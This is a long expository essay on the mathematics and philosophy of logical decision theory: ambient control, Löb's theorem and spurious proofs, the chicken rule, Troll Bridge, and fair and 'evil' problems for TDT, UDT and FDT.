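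An agent can control a program that has no inputs, even though the program's code already fixes what it will return. The agent usually can't work out what that is. It can't work out its own decision either, but it can make facts about that decision true or false as it likes. If it makes "agent() = 1" true, it also makes true everything that follows from it. Nesov called this ambient control, because the agent doesn't exert it from any one location. Part of the agent's work is to find out where in the world its decision matters.

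### Preference as a definition of utility

In the discussion of Slepnev's post, Nesov had already observed that world() is a fixed recipe for computing utility, so it plays the role of the agent's preference rather than describing what can happen. Later in 2010 he dropped the requirement that the recipe be a program.

In the generalised version, we start with a formal theory, such as arithmetic or set theory, and add two symbols. A stands for the action the agent actually takes and U for the utility that actually results. Some axioms define A and others define U. The definition of A is the agent, and the definition of U is its preference. The agent has a list of actions it knows how to carry out, and for each action a on the list it looks for a theorem of the form

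if A = a, then U = u

before acting on the one that promises most.

The agent has to work with the definitions of A and U, not their values. If it knew in advance that A = 2, it could prove that A = 1 implies U = 100,000, or any other number, and it would choose action 1 on that basis. Knowing only the value of U wouldn't help either, because the agent needs to know how U depends on its action, and a single number doesn't contain that information.

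Textbook decision theory starts with a table of each act's utility, but here the table is the end result. The table is unique, because an agent that could prove two different utilities for one action could prove that the action implies a contradiction, and therefore any utility. Such an agent would take the action to get an impossibly high payoff.

In this scheme, the definition of U may refer to any subject matter, including a physical world, several worlds, an infinite set or the agent's own source code. Nesov concluded that in principle nothing is exempt from ambient control, although many definitions fix the same utility whatever the agent does. An agent that cares only about whether the millionth digit of pi is odd has a valid preference, but as far as it can prove, all its actions are equally good. The claim that preference is the only limit is very strong here, since the agent's preference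 determines what counts, and what depends on the choice follows from logic.

Nesov also concluded that an agent needs to value only the actual world. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it doesn't need a prior opinion about a world in which it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. That world appears in the proofs as the consequence of a false supposition, and the agent's apparent ranking of counterfactual worlds is a by-product of the search.

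But this conclusion covers only the alternatives that the agent's own options create, and the heads branch in counterfactual mugging comes from a coin. If the definition of U describes only a world in which the coin landed tails, the agent will prove that paying costs it $100, and will refuse. It will pay only if the definition includes the heads branch, so whether the payer must care about that branch is still open. Slepnev had a similar reservation about his model. It explains what it means to suppose that one had acted differently, but he wrote that an agent that reasoned this way about somebody else's alternatives would "fail miserably".

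Even where the scheme applies, it makes an agent's control depend on how its preference is expressed. A commenter pointed out that two programs may always return the same result even though an agent with limited resources can prove useful things about only one of them. Two agents might then want the same thing, but one might be unable to see how to get it.

### Löb's theorem

Slepnev's argument relied on the agent's ignorance of its own choice. An agent that knows too much about how it searches can lose that protection because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

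Write □P for "P is provable in Peano arithmetic". One might expect arithmetic to prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for every statement P. Löb showed that it proves this only for the statements it proves anyway:

if arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

Gödel's result about consistency is a special case. Let P be "0 = 1". Then □P → P is equivalent to the consistency of arithmetic, so if arithmetic could prove it, arithmetic could also prove that 0 = 1.

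The proof needs three facts about provability, which Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem* lists. If P is provable, then so is □P. If P → Q and P are both provable, then so is Q, and arithmetic can prove this. Arithmetic can also prove that □P implies □□P. Now suppose that arithmetic proves □P → P, and use the standard technique for self-reference to construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Each of the following is then provable:

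1. S → (□S → P), from the construction of S.
2. □S → (□□S → □P), from line 1 and the first two facts.
3. □S → □P, because the third fact supplies □□S.
4. □S → P, from line 3 and the assumption that □P → P.
5. S, because line 4 is exactly what S asserts.
6. □S, because line 5 is provable.
7. P, from lines 4 and 6.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses the theorem to make programs cooperate when they can read each other's code. But the theorem can be very damaging for a single agent choosing between its own options.

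### Taking five dollars instead of ten

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the problem with the program that chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. The program, A(), spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form "if A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The universe, U(), returns the value of the note the program takes.

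The program looks sensible, and we would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10. But let P be the sentence "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then a long enough search will find a proof of it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the program takes the $5.
3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The program doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P has a false condition and is true as well.
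5. So if P is provable, P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use nothing but the two programs' source code, so arithmetic can prove this.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The program finds the proof and takes the $5.

This is a spurious proof, meaning a proof that an act has a bad result which is valid only because the agent doesn't perform the act. Arithmetic also proves that if A() = 10, then U() = 10. Together with the spurious statement, this implies that the program doesn't take the $10, which is true. Thinking for longer wouldn't help the program, because it hasn't made a logical mistake.

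Slepnev's original agent would escape this trap if its search were long enough. It collects all the theorems it can find before acting, so it would find the theorem that gives the actual payoff of taking the $10 as well as the spurious one. By combining them, it could prove that taking the $10 leads to any payoff, however high, so it would take the $10. The trap works only on an agent that acts on the first suitable proof or stops searching before it reaches the proof of the actual payoff.

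In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev credited Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem and built an example of it. His agent accepts proofs from outside, checks them, and acts on any valid proof that an action is best. Action 1 yields 5 and every other action yields 10. A malicious supplier searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and no other action yields more. By Löb's theorem, it finds one. The agent checks the proof, finds it valid, and takes action 1, so it gets 5 instead of 10.

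The same thing can happen by accident. Suppose the universe must do a long calculation before it pays the 10. A genuine proof about the better action must follow the calculation to the end, but a spurious proof can ignore it, since it concerns a branch that the universe never reaches. If the agent's designers save time by having it look first at actions that are likely to have short proofs, it may find the spurious one first.

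Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, traced the danger of self-knowledge more exactly to the agent's knowledge of the order in which it searches for proofs. A proof's existence doesn't imply that the agent will act on it, because the agent might find a different proof first. Löb's theorem therefore applies only if the agent can predict which proof it will find first.

### Playing chicken with the universe

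Nesov devised a remedy in April 2011, and Slepnev published it that December in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. The agent there has an imaginary device that tells it whether any given statement is provable in its formal system, so the length of proofs no longer matters. It follows these steps:

1. If the system proves that the agent won't take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a utility that the system proves would result.
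3. Take the action with the highest utility.

The first step is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", which says that if the agent finds a proof that it won't take an action, it takes that action. If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent never has to apply this rule, because taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false.

In the choice between the notes, a spurious theorem that the $10 leads to nothing would combine with the honest theorem to prove that the agent won't take the $10. The rule excludes any such proof, so the spurious theorem can't be provable. That leaves only the honest theorem, so the agent takes the $10. In general, the system can't prove of any action that the agent won't take it, so assuming that the agent takes it never produces a contradiction. Each alternative looks to the agent like a consistent description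 of a possible world, although only one describes what happens. As Slepnev put it, determinism is still there but just beyond the formal system's reach.

By design, the rule makes the agent like the one Askell described, who defies any prediction he is shown. It also supports, in an odd way, Levi's weaker thesis that a deliberating agent must regard all its options as serious possibilities. Levi presented this as a requirement of rationality, but here it is an engineering choice, made because the agent's comparisons may be useless without it.

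Benson-Tilsen showed that for one class of agents there is no alternative. These agents use the same imaginary device to test the possible utilities of each action in a fixed order, and they record the first one they can prove. They then choose the action with the highest recorded utility. Suppose such an agent tests 5 first for the $5 note and 0 first for the $10 note. If it were provable that the agent won't take the $10, every utility would be provable for that action, so the agent would record 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and take the $5. So if its refusal of the $10 is provable, it does refuse. By Löb's theorem, the refusal is therefore provable, and the agent takes the $5.

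If the agent instead starts with the highest possible utility for every action, a proof that it refuses the $10 would give taking the $10 the top score, and the agent would take it. This order is another form of the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other order guarantees the best action if the designer knows which actions and outcomes are possible but not which action leads to which outcome.

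He wasn't happy with the result, since the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. It is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. The rule also fits badly with probabilities. The obvious equivalent is to take any action whose probability is zero, but in one leading framework this may only raise its probability to an infinitesimal.

A more basic limitation is that the chicken rule stops the agent from proving silly things about its options but doesn't ensure that it can prove anything useful about them. If the agent can't prove a utility for some action, Slepnev's only instruction is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". He thought this would often happen in games whose players have different payoffs.

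### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) describes a problem in which the repair itself causes the trouble. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the first version, the dumb reason is that the agent's logic is inconsistent:

| | Peano arithmetic is consistent | Peano arithmetic is inconsistent |
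|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Don't cross | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes whichever action it can prove has the highest utility, using a method that avoids spurious proofs in problems like the one with the two notes. Almost everybody believes arithmetic is consistent, so the agent would be fine if it walked across. But it can reason as follows.

1. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10, and suppose that I cross anyway.
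2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing leads to something better than −10. So arithmetic proves two different results of crossing, and therefore proves that I don't cross.
3. But I have crossed on the strength of a proof, and arithmetic can check this. So it also proves that I do cross, and it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if it is provable that crossing leads to −10, crossing really does lead to −10.
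6. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing leads to −10.

The agent can also prove that staying put is worth 0, so it doesn't cross.

One commenter thought this reasoning was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that it is consistent, which only an inconsistent agent can prove. Demski accepts that an agent which acts only on proofs can't be expected to cross, because it can't prove that its logic is consistent. He objects that the agent becomes certain that crossing would lead to disaster, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He compares the agent to a chess player who rejects a move because only a madman would play it, before working out what the move would lead to. The player may think the move mad only because he has already rejected it.

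The second version answers the commenter better because the agent can weigh risks. It gives probability 1 to whatever is provable and maximises expected utility. It also follows a version of the chicken rule, which makes it cross if the probability that it will cross is zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. Suppose again that crossing provably leads to −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So crossing would lead to −10, and by Löb's theorem this is provable.

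The agent refuses to cross no matter how unlikely it initially thought an explosion was. It would still refuse if an explosion lowered its utility by only 0.000001 and a safe crossing raised it by 10. An agent willing to take risks ought to accept this one, so in this case both the decision and the reasoning are wrong.

Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem either. Demski considers an agent that learns from repeated crossings and sometimes crosses at random to explore, and he has the troll count random crossings as dumb. Such an agent might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

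Demski calls the problem "the real smoking lesion". The agent at the bridge refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of a fault in its logic, just as a follower of EDT gives up smoking in Skyrms's example because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Both agents evaluate an act by adding it to what they know and seeing what follows, as they would with an observation. This supports the causal theorist's suspicion that provable dependence is a kind of correlation, although the same method earns the million in Newcomb's problem.

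### Proposals for replacing the chicken rule

Demski describes the position as a catch-22. Agents need the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but at the bridge the rule itself leads to a bad proof.

One early idea was to tell silly conditionals from serious ones by the lengths of their proofs. "If I take the $10, I get nothing" would be silly if the shortest way to prove it were to prove first that I won't take the $10. Slepnev replied in 2011 that one can defeat any such test by changing the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. Troll Bridge began as a counterexample to a later version of the idea. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents it without the bridge or troll, as a choice between a safe action worth 5 and another that is worth 10 unless the agent's theory is inconsistent.

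Another suggestion was to assume, for the purposes of the proof, that each copy of the agent has a tiny chance of acting at random, so that no action is impossible. Slepnev objected that this gives the intended results only if all the copies deviate together. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent and the predictor's copy of it deviate independently, a deviation by the agent is no evidence about the prediction, and the advantage of taking one box disappears.

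Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to choose the worse of two actions, and will choose the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If the agent conditions on taking the better action, it concludes that it has been damaged and would pay a lot to be reset. The better action has a nonzero probability, so this calculation is well defined, but it is the wrong calculation for choosing an action. Forcing an agent to try every action is also dangerous because, as Demski points out, it would eventually press a button that destroys the world.

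Another approach is to weaken the agent's logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, often used in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid Löb's theorem while still modelling something like human knowledge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski had raised a general worry about loosening an agent's logic. Every ordinary standard for beliefs favours a tighter connection with logic, because a loose one leaves the agent open to losing bets. If the looseness is there only to get the agent over the bridge, any improvement in its beliefs may once again stop it from crossing.

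A related problem is that Löb's theorem makes it hard for a proof-based agent to trust its successors. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that agents reasoning probabilistically don't have this problem. But the second version of Troll Bridge shows that probabilistic reasoning isn't enough when the agent is still certain of whatever it can prove.

Demski's own proposal in 2021 was to separate an agent's ordinary conditional expectations, which must respect proofs, from its counterfactual expectations, which guide its choices and needn't respect proofs. A proof-based agent treats the two as the same. Once they are separated, the argument at the bridge fails at the step from "it is provable that crossing is bad" to "I don't cross on the merits", because the agent could have such a proof and still expect a utility of 10 from crossing.

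For some time Eisenstat favoured a permissive version of this view, on which almost any counterfactual expectations are rational. The only requirement is that if the agent performs an act, what it expected to follow must actually follow. Demski thinks this permits too much, because if an agent's two kinds of expectation differ, somebody can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. He wants the two kinds to agree in every situation the agent really meets, and to differ only inside a hypothetical argument like the one about the bridge. If both expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying put, nobody can exploit the agent, it crosses safely, and the damaging proof never starts.

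The troll could respond by punishing any agent whose two expectations would differ. Demski answered that this troll would be punishing everyone who decides differently from EDT, and since EDT doesn't cross, there would be no reason to think the agent should. That seems fair, but it shows that the proposal relies heavily on a judgement about which trolls are worth defeating. The larger weakness is that Demski hadn't constructed such an agent. He described constraints that would make the two expectations converge as the agent learned, but left the mathematics as an open problem. He also said that none of these proposals deals with counterfactual mugging.

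### A limit on proof

These failures all depend on the agent's program, including the order in which it searches, when it stops, and what it does when it learns something about its own choice. They don't depend on the agent's preferences. The spurious proof about the two notes uses only the fact that the agent ranks 5 above 0. The same seven steps would lead the agent to the worse option if it ranked outcomes by paper clips, other people's happiness, or the pleasure of having chosen freely.

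An agent that decides by proof therefore can't safely have a proof of what it will do while it is still deciding, even though the fact is true and follows from code it can read. This limit on what the agent can safely know qualifies the claim about preference, because a fact may bear on everything the agent cares about and still be unusable before it acts.

Suppose an agent values proving what it will do before it does it, as an end in itself. Nesov's scheme lets us define a utility that depends on this, so the preference is legitimate. But if the agent follows the chicken rule and its logic is sound, the preference will never be satisfied. A proof that it will take the $10 would also prove that it won't take the $5, and the rule would then require it to take the $5.

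## 2010 to 2017: problems that reward the algorithm instead of the choice

The easiest way to compare decision theories is by how much their followers earn, as one-boxers do when they point to their million, but anyone can design a problem that penalizes a particular theory. For example, a predictor can pay $1,000,000 to everybody except that theory's followers, whatever they choose. Causal theorists say that Newcomb's predictor treats them in much the same way. We therefore need to know which problems are a proper test before we judge theories by earnings. Most proposals allow the payoff to depend on an agent's choice, but not on the algorithm that made it.

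### Alphabetical order

In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a parent choosing between box A, which holds $1,000, and box B, which holds $2,000. A superintelligence that can read her thoughts will kill her daughter unless she picks box A because it comes first in the alphabet. Picking box A to save the child doesn't meet this condition, because she would still be choosing by consequences. A human may be unable to comply. A program that can edit its own source code could add an exception for this one decision, and Yudkowsky would think poorly of a program that didn't.

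Arbital's *Fair problem class* has a smaller example. An agent gets $10 if it chooses X over Y because X comes first in the alphabet, and nothing if it chooses X because it wants money. Two agents can therefore make the same choice and receive different payoffs. That can't happen in a fair, or extensional, problem, where the payoff depends on what the agent chooses and not on the algorithm that produced the choice.

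Yudkowsky had a narrow and a broad version of this idea. In an action-determined problem, the payoff depends on the agent only through actions it has already taken. In a decision-determined problem, the payoff may also depend on what the agent will choose in a decision it actually faces at some point. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends on the agent's choice twice, once when the predictor fills the box and again when the agent reaches for it. Because the predictor moves first, the problem is decision-determined but not action-determined.

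These conditions apply to how a problem works, because a record of past payoffs can mislead. Suppose everyone who has had vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who has had vaccine B was ill for a month. People with a certain gene would be ill for just a day after vaccine B, but by coincidence none of them has had it. The record therefore suggests that the result depends only on the choice, when it also depends on the gene. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem also fails these conditions, because it penalises a method of choosing. He says in a footnote that the predictor leaves the box empty if it foresees that you will decide by tossing a coin.

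No agent can beat a CDT agent on action-determined problems. For the broader class of decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky invents an agent called Gloria, who works out what an agent making each possible choice would earn, then makes the most profitable choice. If she knows how such a problem works, no agent can systematically do better on it. A CDT agent who could rewrite himself in advance would turn himself into a copy of Gloria.

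A causal theorist can object that the broader class is arbitrary. On this view, choosing is a way to produce effects, and a predictor who pays people in advance for what they will choose is no more relevant than one who pays them for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man is stranded in the desert and a stranger could drive him home. The man promises a reward, but he can't lie convincingly, and both know that he will have no reason to pay once he is home, so the stranger leaves him there. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the stranger $20 and the reward is $100. The stranger has no opinion about rationality and cares only whether this passenger will pay.

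This is a good answer, since people try to predict one another all the time. Yudkowsky adds that the predictions needn't be accurate. If the way others treat you depends on your future choices by even 0.0001, CDT gets the expected utilities slightly wrong. But realism doesn't separate fair problems from unfair ones, because ordinary life contains unfair problems too. For example, someone in hospital may care whether you visited her out of affection or duty, although you made the same choice either way.

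### Timeless decision theory

Gloria is only a stipulation, and Yudkowsky wanted a general theory that would choose as she does, so he developed timeless decision theory (TDT). He had listed its main ideas in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, after Wei Dai asked why he hadn't mentioned earlier that TDT was mostly about logical uncertainty, uncertainty about things that pure reasoning could settle.

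The theory starts from causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Yudkowsky adds a point to the diagram for the abstract computation that the agent is carrying out. Its value is fixed but not yet known, like the answer to a sum that nobody has done. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from this point to the agent's act and another runs to the simulation that the predictor used. For each possible output, the agent calculates

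EU(output) = Σ P(outcome | the computation returns that output) × U(outcome)

and it returns the output with the highest value. The output "one box" comes with a full box, so the agent takes one box. If the predictor only probably runs a matching computation, the diagram can include that doubt, and the agent still takes one box as long as a match is likely enough.

In Yudkowsky's version of the smoking lesion, a gene causes both throat abscesses and a habit of chewing gum, but chewing gum protects the throat. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. The gene does not depend on the agent's computation, so a TDT agent chews the gum. It makes the same choice as an EDT agent in Newcomb's problem and the same choice as a CDT agent here.

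Yudkowsky admits that a TDT agent considers impossible worlds. Its computation has only one output, so every world it imagines in which it chooses differently is logically impossible. But the agent doesn't know which worlds those are until it has finished deciding. He objects that CDT agents imagine worlds they could *know* to be impossible, in which the same computation gives one answer to the predictor and a different answer to the agent.

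### When Omega simulates somebody else

A TDT agent was supposed to match Gloria on every decision-determined problem it fully understood. *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), by the LessWrong contributor drnickbone, describes two problems where the agent seems to do worse than Gloria. For contrast, the post begins with a plainly unfair problem called Discrimination. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds $1,000,000 unless Omega detects that the agent runs TDT.

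The first of the new problems uses the same two boxes. Omega announces that, before the agent came in, it simulated a TDT agent facing this problem, regardless of how the real agent thinks. Omega put the million in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the simulated agent took both.

A TDT agent can prove that its choice matches the simulated agent's, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent can follow the same proof, conclude that the simulated agent took one box, and so take both boxes for $1,001,000. Any other agent that doesn't run TDT can do the same. If Omega raises the sum in box A towards a million, these agents earn almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

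In the other problem there are ten numbered boxes, and the agent may take only one. Omega has run many simulations of a TDT agent and put $1,000,000 in the box that agent was least likely to take, or in the lowest-numbered of these if there was a tie. The TDT agent can't take its least likely box with a probability above 10%, so its best plan is to take each box with equal probability. Omega then puts the money in box 1, and the TDT agent finds it one time in ten. All other agents work this out, take box 1 and get the $1,000,000.

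| | TDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two boxes, simulated TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Ten boxes, simulated TDT agent | $100,000 on average | $1,000,000 |

Only Discrimination clearly breaks Yudkowsky's rule, since in the other problems Omega pays the real agent according to which boxes it takes. One commenter replied that the other problems use the same trick less openly, because their rules mention TDT by name. An agent running TDT-prime, which is TDT with some irrelevant difference in its code, could tell that it isn't the agent in the simulation, so it would take both boxes and win. Another commenter objected that everyone except a TDT agent knows that they are not inside Omega's simulation, and that a TDT agent lacks this knowledge because of what it is, not because of anything it chooses.

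drnickbone had two doubts about TDT-prime. If tiny differences in code allow agents to treat their choices as unconnected, near-copies may stop cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. A commenter thought an agent could avoid this. Let Alice and Bob be TDT programs that differ only in a line giving their names, and suppose Omega simulated Alice. Alice reads about a program just like herself that is reading about itself, and Bob doesn't, so they are in different positions. In a prisoner's dilemma with each other, both read about a near-copy that is reading about them. Their positions are then the same, and they can cooperate. The other doubt is harder to answer. Whichever exact version of TDT Omega simulates will do worse than all the rest, so no version is the best on every such problem.

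A further variant removes the favouritism. Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. The CDT agent still takes both boxes and averages $501,000, while the TDT agent averages $500,000. But the TDT agent would lose by copying its rival. These are an agent's average payoffs when Omega is equally likely to have simulated it or the other agent:

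| | Other agent takes one box | Other agent takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Take both boxes | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Taking one box is worth $499,000 more than taking both in either column. The CDT agent gets $1,000 more than a TDT opponent only because the opponent's choice benefits both of them so much. The best result available to an agent may therefore be worse than the best result anyone gets, even when both agents face the same odds.

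The definition of a fair problem is also difficult to apply, because deciding whether the payoff depends only on the choice requires knowing what depends on what, and causal decision theory and TDT disagree about that. In drnickbone's first problem, for example, a causal theorist will say that a TDT agent that took both boxes would get $1,001,000, because the million is already there. A TDT theorist will say it would not, because the simulated agent would have taken both boxes too.

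### Evil problems and an optimality theorem

Late in 2014, Benja Fallenstein made these ideas precise with provability logic, which uses the symbol □ to mean "it is provable in Peano arithmetic that". A decision problem is a list of formulas, one for each outcome, with a gap where the agent's action goes. Once an action fills the gap, exactly one of the formulas is true. A decision theory is a list of formulas, one for each action, with a gap where the problem goes, and it may refer to the problem only inside a □. This restriction represents an agent that can prove things about its world but can't simulate it, because the world contains the agent and the simulation would never end. A standard theorem about self-reference guarantees that every theory has a definite action and a definite outcome on every problem.

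If *a* and *b* are the actions of two agents and P(*a*) and P(*b*) are their outcomes, a problem is provably extensional when the logic proves

(*a* ↔ *b*) → (P(*a*) ↔ P(*b*)).

In words, agents that act alike end up with the same outcome.

Fallenstein then showed how to build an "evil" problem for any decision theory T. An agent gets the second-best outcome if it takes the action T would take in this same problem, and the best outcome if it takes any other action. The problem is provably extensional, because the outcome depends only on whether the agent's action matches a fixed standard. T therefore always gets the second-best outcome, while a very simple rival that always takes some other action gets the best.

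An agent that uses the proof-based version of UDT must press a left or a right button. Its evil problem pays $1 for pressing the button that this agent would press and $2 for pressing the other. The agent looks for a proof that one of the buttons leads to $2, and if it finds none, it looks for a proof that one of them leads to $1. It can prove that whichever button it presses will be the one that pays $1, since the same formulas determine both. As far as it can prove, it will get $1 whatever it does, so it presses the button it tests first. If that is the left one, the left button pays $1 and the right button pays $2, which would be a very easy decision for anyone else.

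The optimality theorem seems to contradict this. Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem, we can add a true axiom to arithmetic so that a UDT agent using the stronger system gets the best outcome any agent could get. Since the problem is extensional, each action has one outcome, which the axiom can list. The agent searches for the best outcome first. Its axioms are true, so it never finds a proof that an action leads to a better outcome than it does. It therefore reaches the proof about the best available action and performs that action.

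The two results are consistent, since no single theory does best on every extensional problem, but for each extensional problem some version of UDT does best. If we give the agent with the buttons the axiom "left pays $1 and right pays $2", it presses right and gets $2, because the problem still uses the old agent, without the axiom, as its standard. But the agent with the axiom is a new decision theory, and Fallenstein's method produces an evil problem for that theory too.

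An axiom that lists the payoffs nearly gives the agent the answer. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* contains a more informative theorem, which Fallenstein proved after a commenter's suggestion. On any provably extensional problem, UDT does at least as well as a rival theory if UDT's axioms allow it to prove what the rival does and what outcome the rival gets. For any given problem, a sufficiently strong statement of consistency can replace a special axiom, because it settles every formula that can come up there. But the evil problems show that the next problem can always require a stronger statement.

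The same commenter had suggested that evil problems are about computing power. The rival has to work out what UDT does before it can do something different, so it thinks for longer, and an agent with eleven years to think might well beat an agent with ten. The commenter withdrew this suggestion after noticing a case like drnickbone's, in which a UDT agent is told that its CDT rival takes both boxes, and Omega fills box B according to what a UDT agent does *after being told this*. The extra information doesn't help the UDT agent win the extra $1,000.

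This case doesn't violate the improved theorem, which requires the agent to know the rival's payoff as well as its choice. Suppose we gave both the real and the simulated UDT agent an axiom that the rival takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. Each agent would then take both boxes, so Omega would have left box B empty and the axiom would be false. The agent therefore can't know that the rival gets $1,001,000, however much time it has.

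### Predictors that use proofs

In Fallenstein's extensional problems, the world runs the agent and responds to what it does. The optimality theorem fails if the world instead searches for a proof of what the agent will do. Marcello Herreshoff helped work out a pair of problems that show this. In problem L, the agent gets a prize if and only if arithmetic proves that it will press the left button. Problem R is the same except that the proof must be about the right button.

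An agent that always presses left wins in L, and one that always presses right wins in R. But no decision theory of Fallenstein's kind can win in both.

1. The agent's choice depends on the problem only through what arithmetic can prove about it.
2. If arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove everything. The agent would then find the same proofs in both problems and press the same button in both.
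3. So if the agent presses left in L and right in R, arithmetic is consistent. Arithmetic can prove this conditional statement.
4. Suppose the agent wins both prizes. Then arithmetic proves that it presses left in L and right in R.
5. Arithmetic therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do.

Since arithmetic is consistent, the agent loses at least one prize. It may lose even if it presses the correct button in both problems, because the prize goes to agents whose choice is provable.

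By Fallenstein's definition, these problems aren't fair. Consider two agents, one that always presses left and one that presses left only if arithmetic is consistent. Both press left, so an observer who sees only the buttons can't tell them apart. But arithmetic can prove only of the first agent that it presses left, and only that agent gets the prize in problem L.

This limits the theorem to problems that really have only one player, where the outcome depends only on the agent's action. It doesn't cover cases where a predictor reasons about the agent instead of running a copy of it, as a person does when predicting a colleague's decision, or as a program does when predicting another program with more computing power.

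### The agent that simulates its predictor

A third problem arises when an agent is too good at predicting its predictor. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modest computing power and can reason about the agent only in general terms, while the agent has enough power to run the predictor's whole calculation. The agent does so and learns what is in the opaque box. Since the contents are now a known fact, taking both boxes provably yields $1,000 more. But the predictor can foresee that such an agent will take both boxes, so it has left the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. An agent too slow to run the predictor might have got $1 million.

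Wei Dai believes that the philosopher Gary Drescher devised this problem as a simplified version of a bargaining puzzle. In the bargaining game, a human and a UDT agent that can simulate him each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars he or it wrote. Otherwise both get nothing. The human knows little about UDT but has heard that it predicts very well, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, which is the best reply. It gets $1 and he gets $9, although the agent is by far the better reasoner.

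Chris Leong asked whether the simulation version of Newcomb's problem is fair. It seems fair in that the predictor tries to respond only to the agent's choice, but the predictor is reliable only for some algorithms. An agent too complicated to predict reliably will be treated differently from a simple agent that makes the same choice. Another contributor, who had defined three equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT, said that this problem fits none of them and that nobody had yet found such a class for ordinary programs that don't rely on imaginary devices for testing provability.

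Repeating the game may make the problem fair again. If the predictor learns from every earlier round, it will eventually learn how the agent behaves, whatever the agent's source code is. Then only the agent's policy matters. So fairness may depend on whether the predictor has seen the agent play before, as well as on the rules for a single round.

Wei Dai doubted that anybody should separate fair problems from unfair ones. He had suggested that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and Leong replied that the real world can be unfair. Wei Dai agreed that classifying problems helps in studying the technical properties of a particular theory. The only other motive he could see was to excuse a theory from problems it can't solve, and he thought this problem could be solved without doing worse on others. He would rather look for the theory that makes the best trade-offs across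 the problems that people, or their AIs, will face.

He supported his optimism by arguing that theories can be combined. Suppose one theory does well when the agent can simulate its predictor and badly otherwise, and another does the reverse. An agent could first work out which kind of problem it faces and then apply the appropriate theory. This works only if the predictor doesn't respond to the combination itself. The combined procedure is also a decision theory, so it has its own evil problem. Wei Dai may well be right about this problem, but the method can't be extended to all of them.

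### Weighing problems instead of excluding them

By 2017, known results had shown that no theory is best on every extensional problem. Yudkowsky and Soares still hoped that FDT, their successor to TDT, would match or beat all its rivals on fair problems, "if a satisfactory notion of 'fairness' can be formalized". Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. This excludes problems in which a mind reader pays people because they *would* take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

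Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in a footnote that the definition isn't finished. Suppose Fiona follows FDT, and someone has a copy of her and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, while a CDT agent called Carl might win. They think Fiona's result in "act differently from Fiona" should be compared with Carl's result in "act differently from Carl". But they don't know how to find the matching problem in general, or whether there always is one.

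*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a more recent essay in defence of FDT, tries to make such matching do all the work. Its author gives every problem a weight, multiplies each theory's payoff by the weight, and adds up the results. In "Newcomb's Revenge", the agent can take $1,000, and it gets a further $1,000,000 if a simulation of it would take both boxes in an ordinary Newcomb's problem. CDT earns $1,001,000 and FDT earns $1,000. In "Newcomb's Apology", the million goes to agents that would take one box, and the two theories' earnings are reversed. If *n*, *r* and *a* are the weights of Newcomb's problem, the Revenge and the Apology, then FDT leads CDT by

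999,000*n* + 1,000,000(*a* − *r*).

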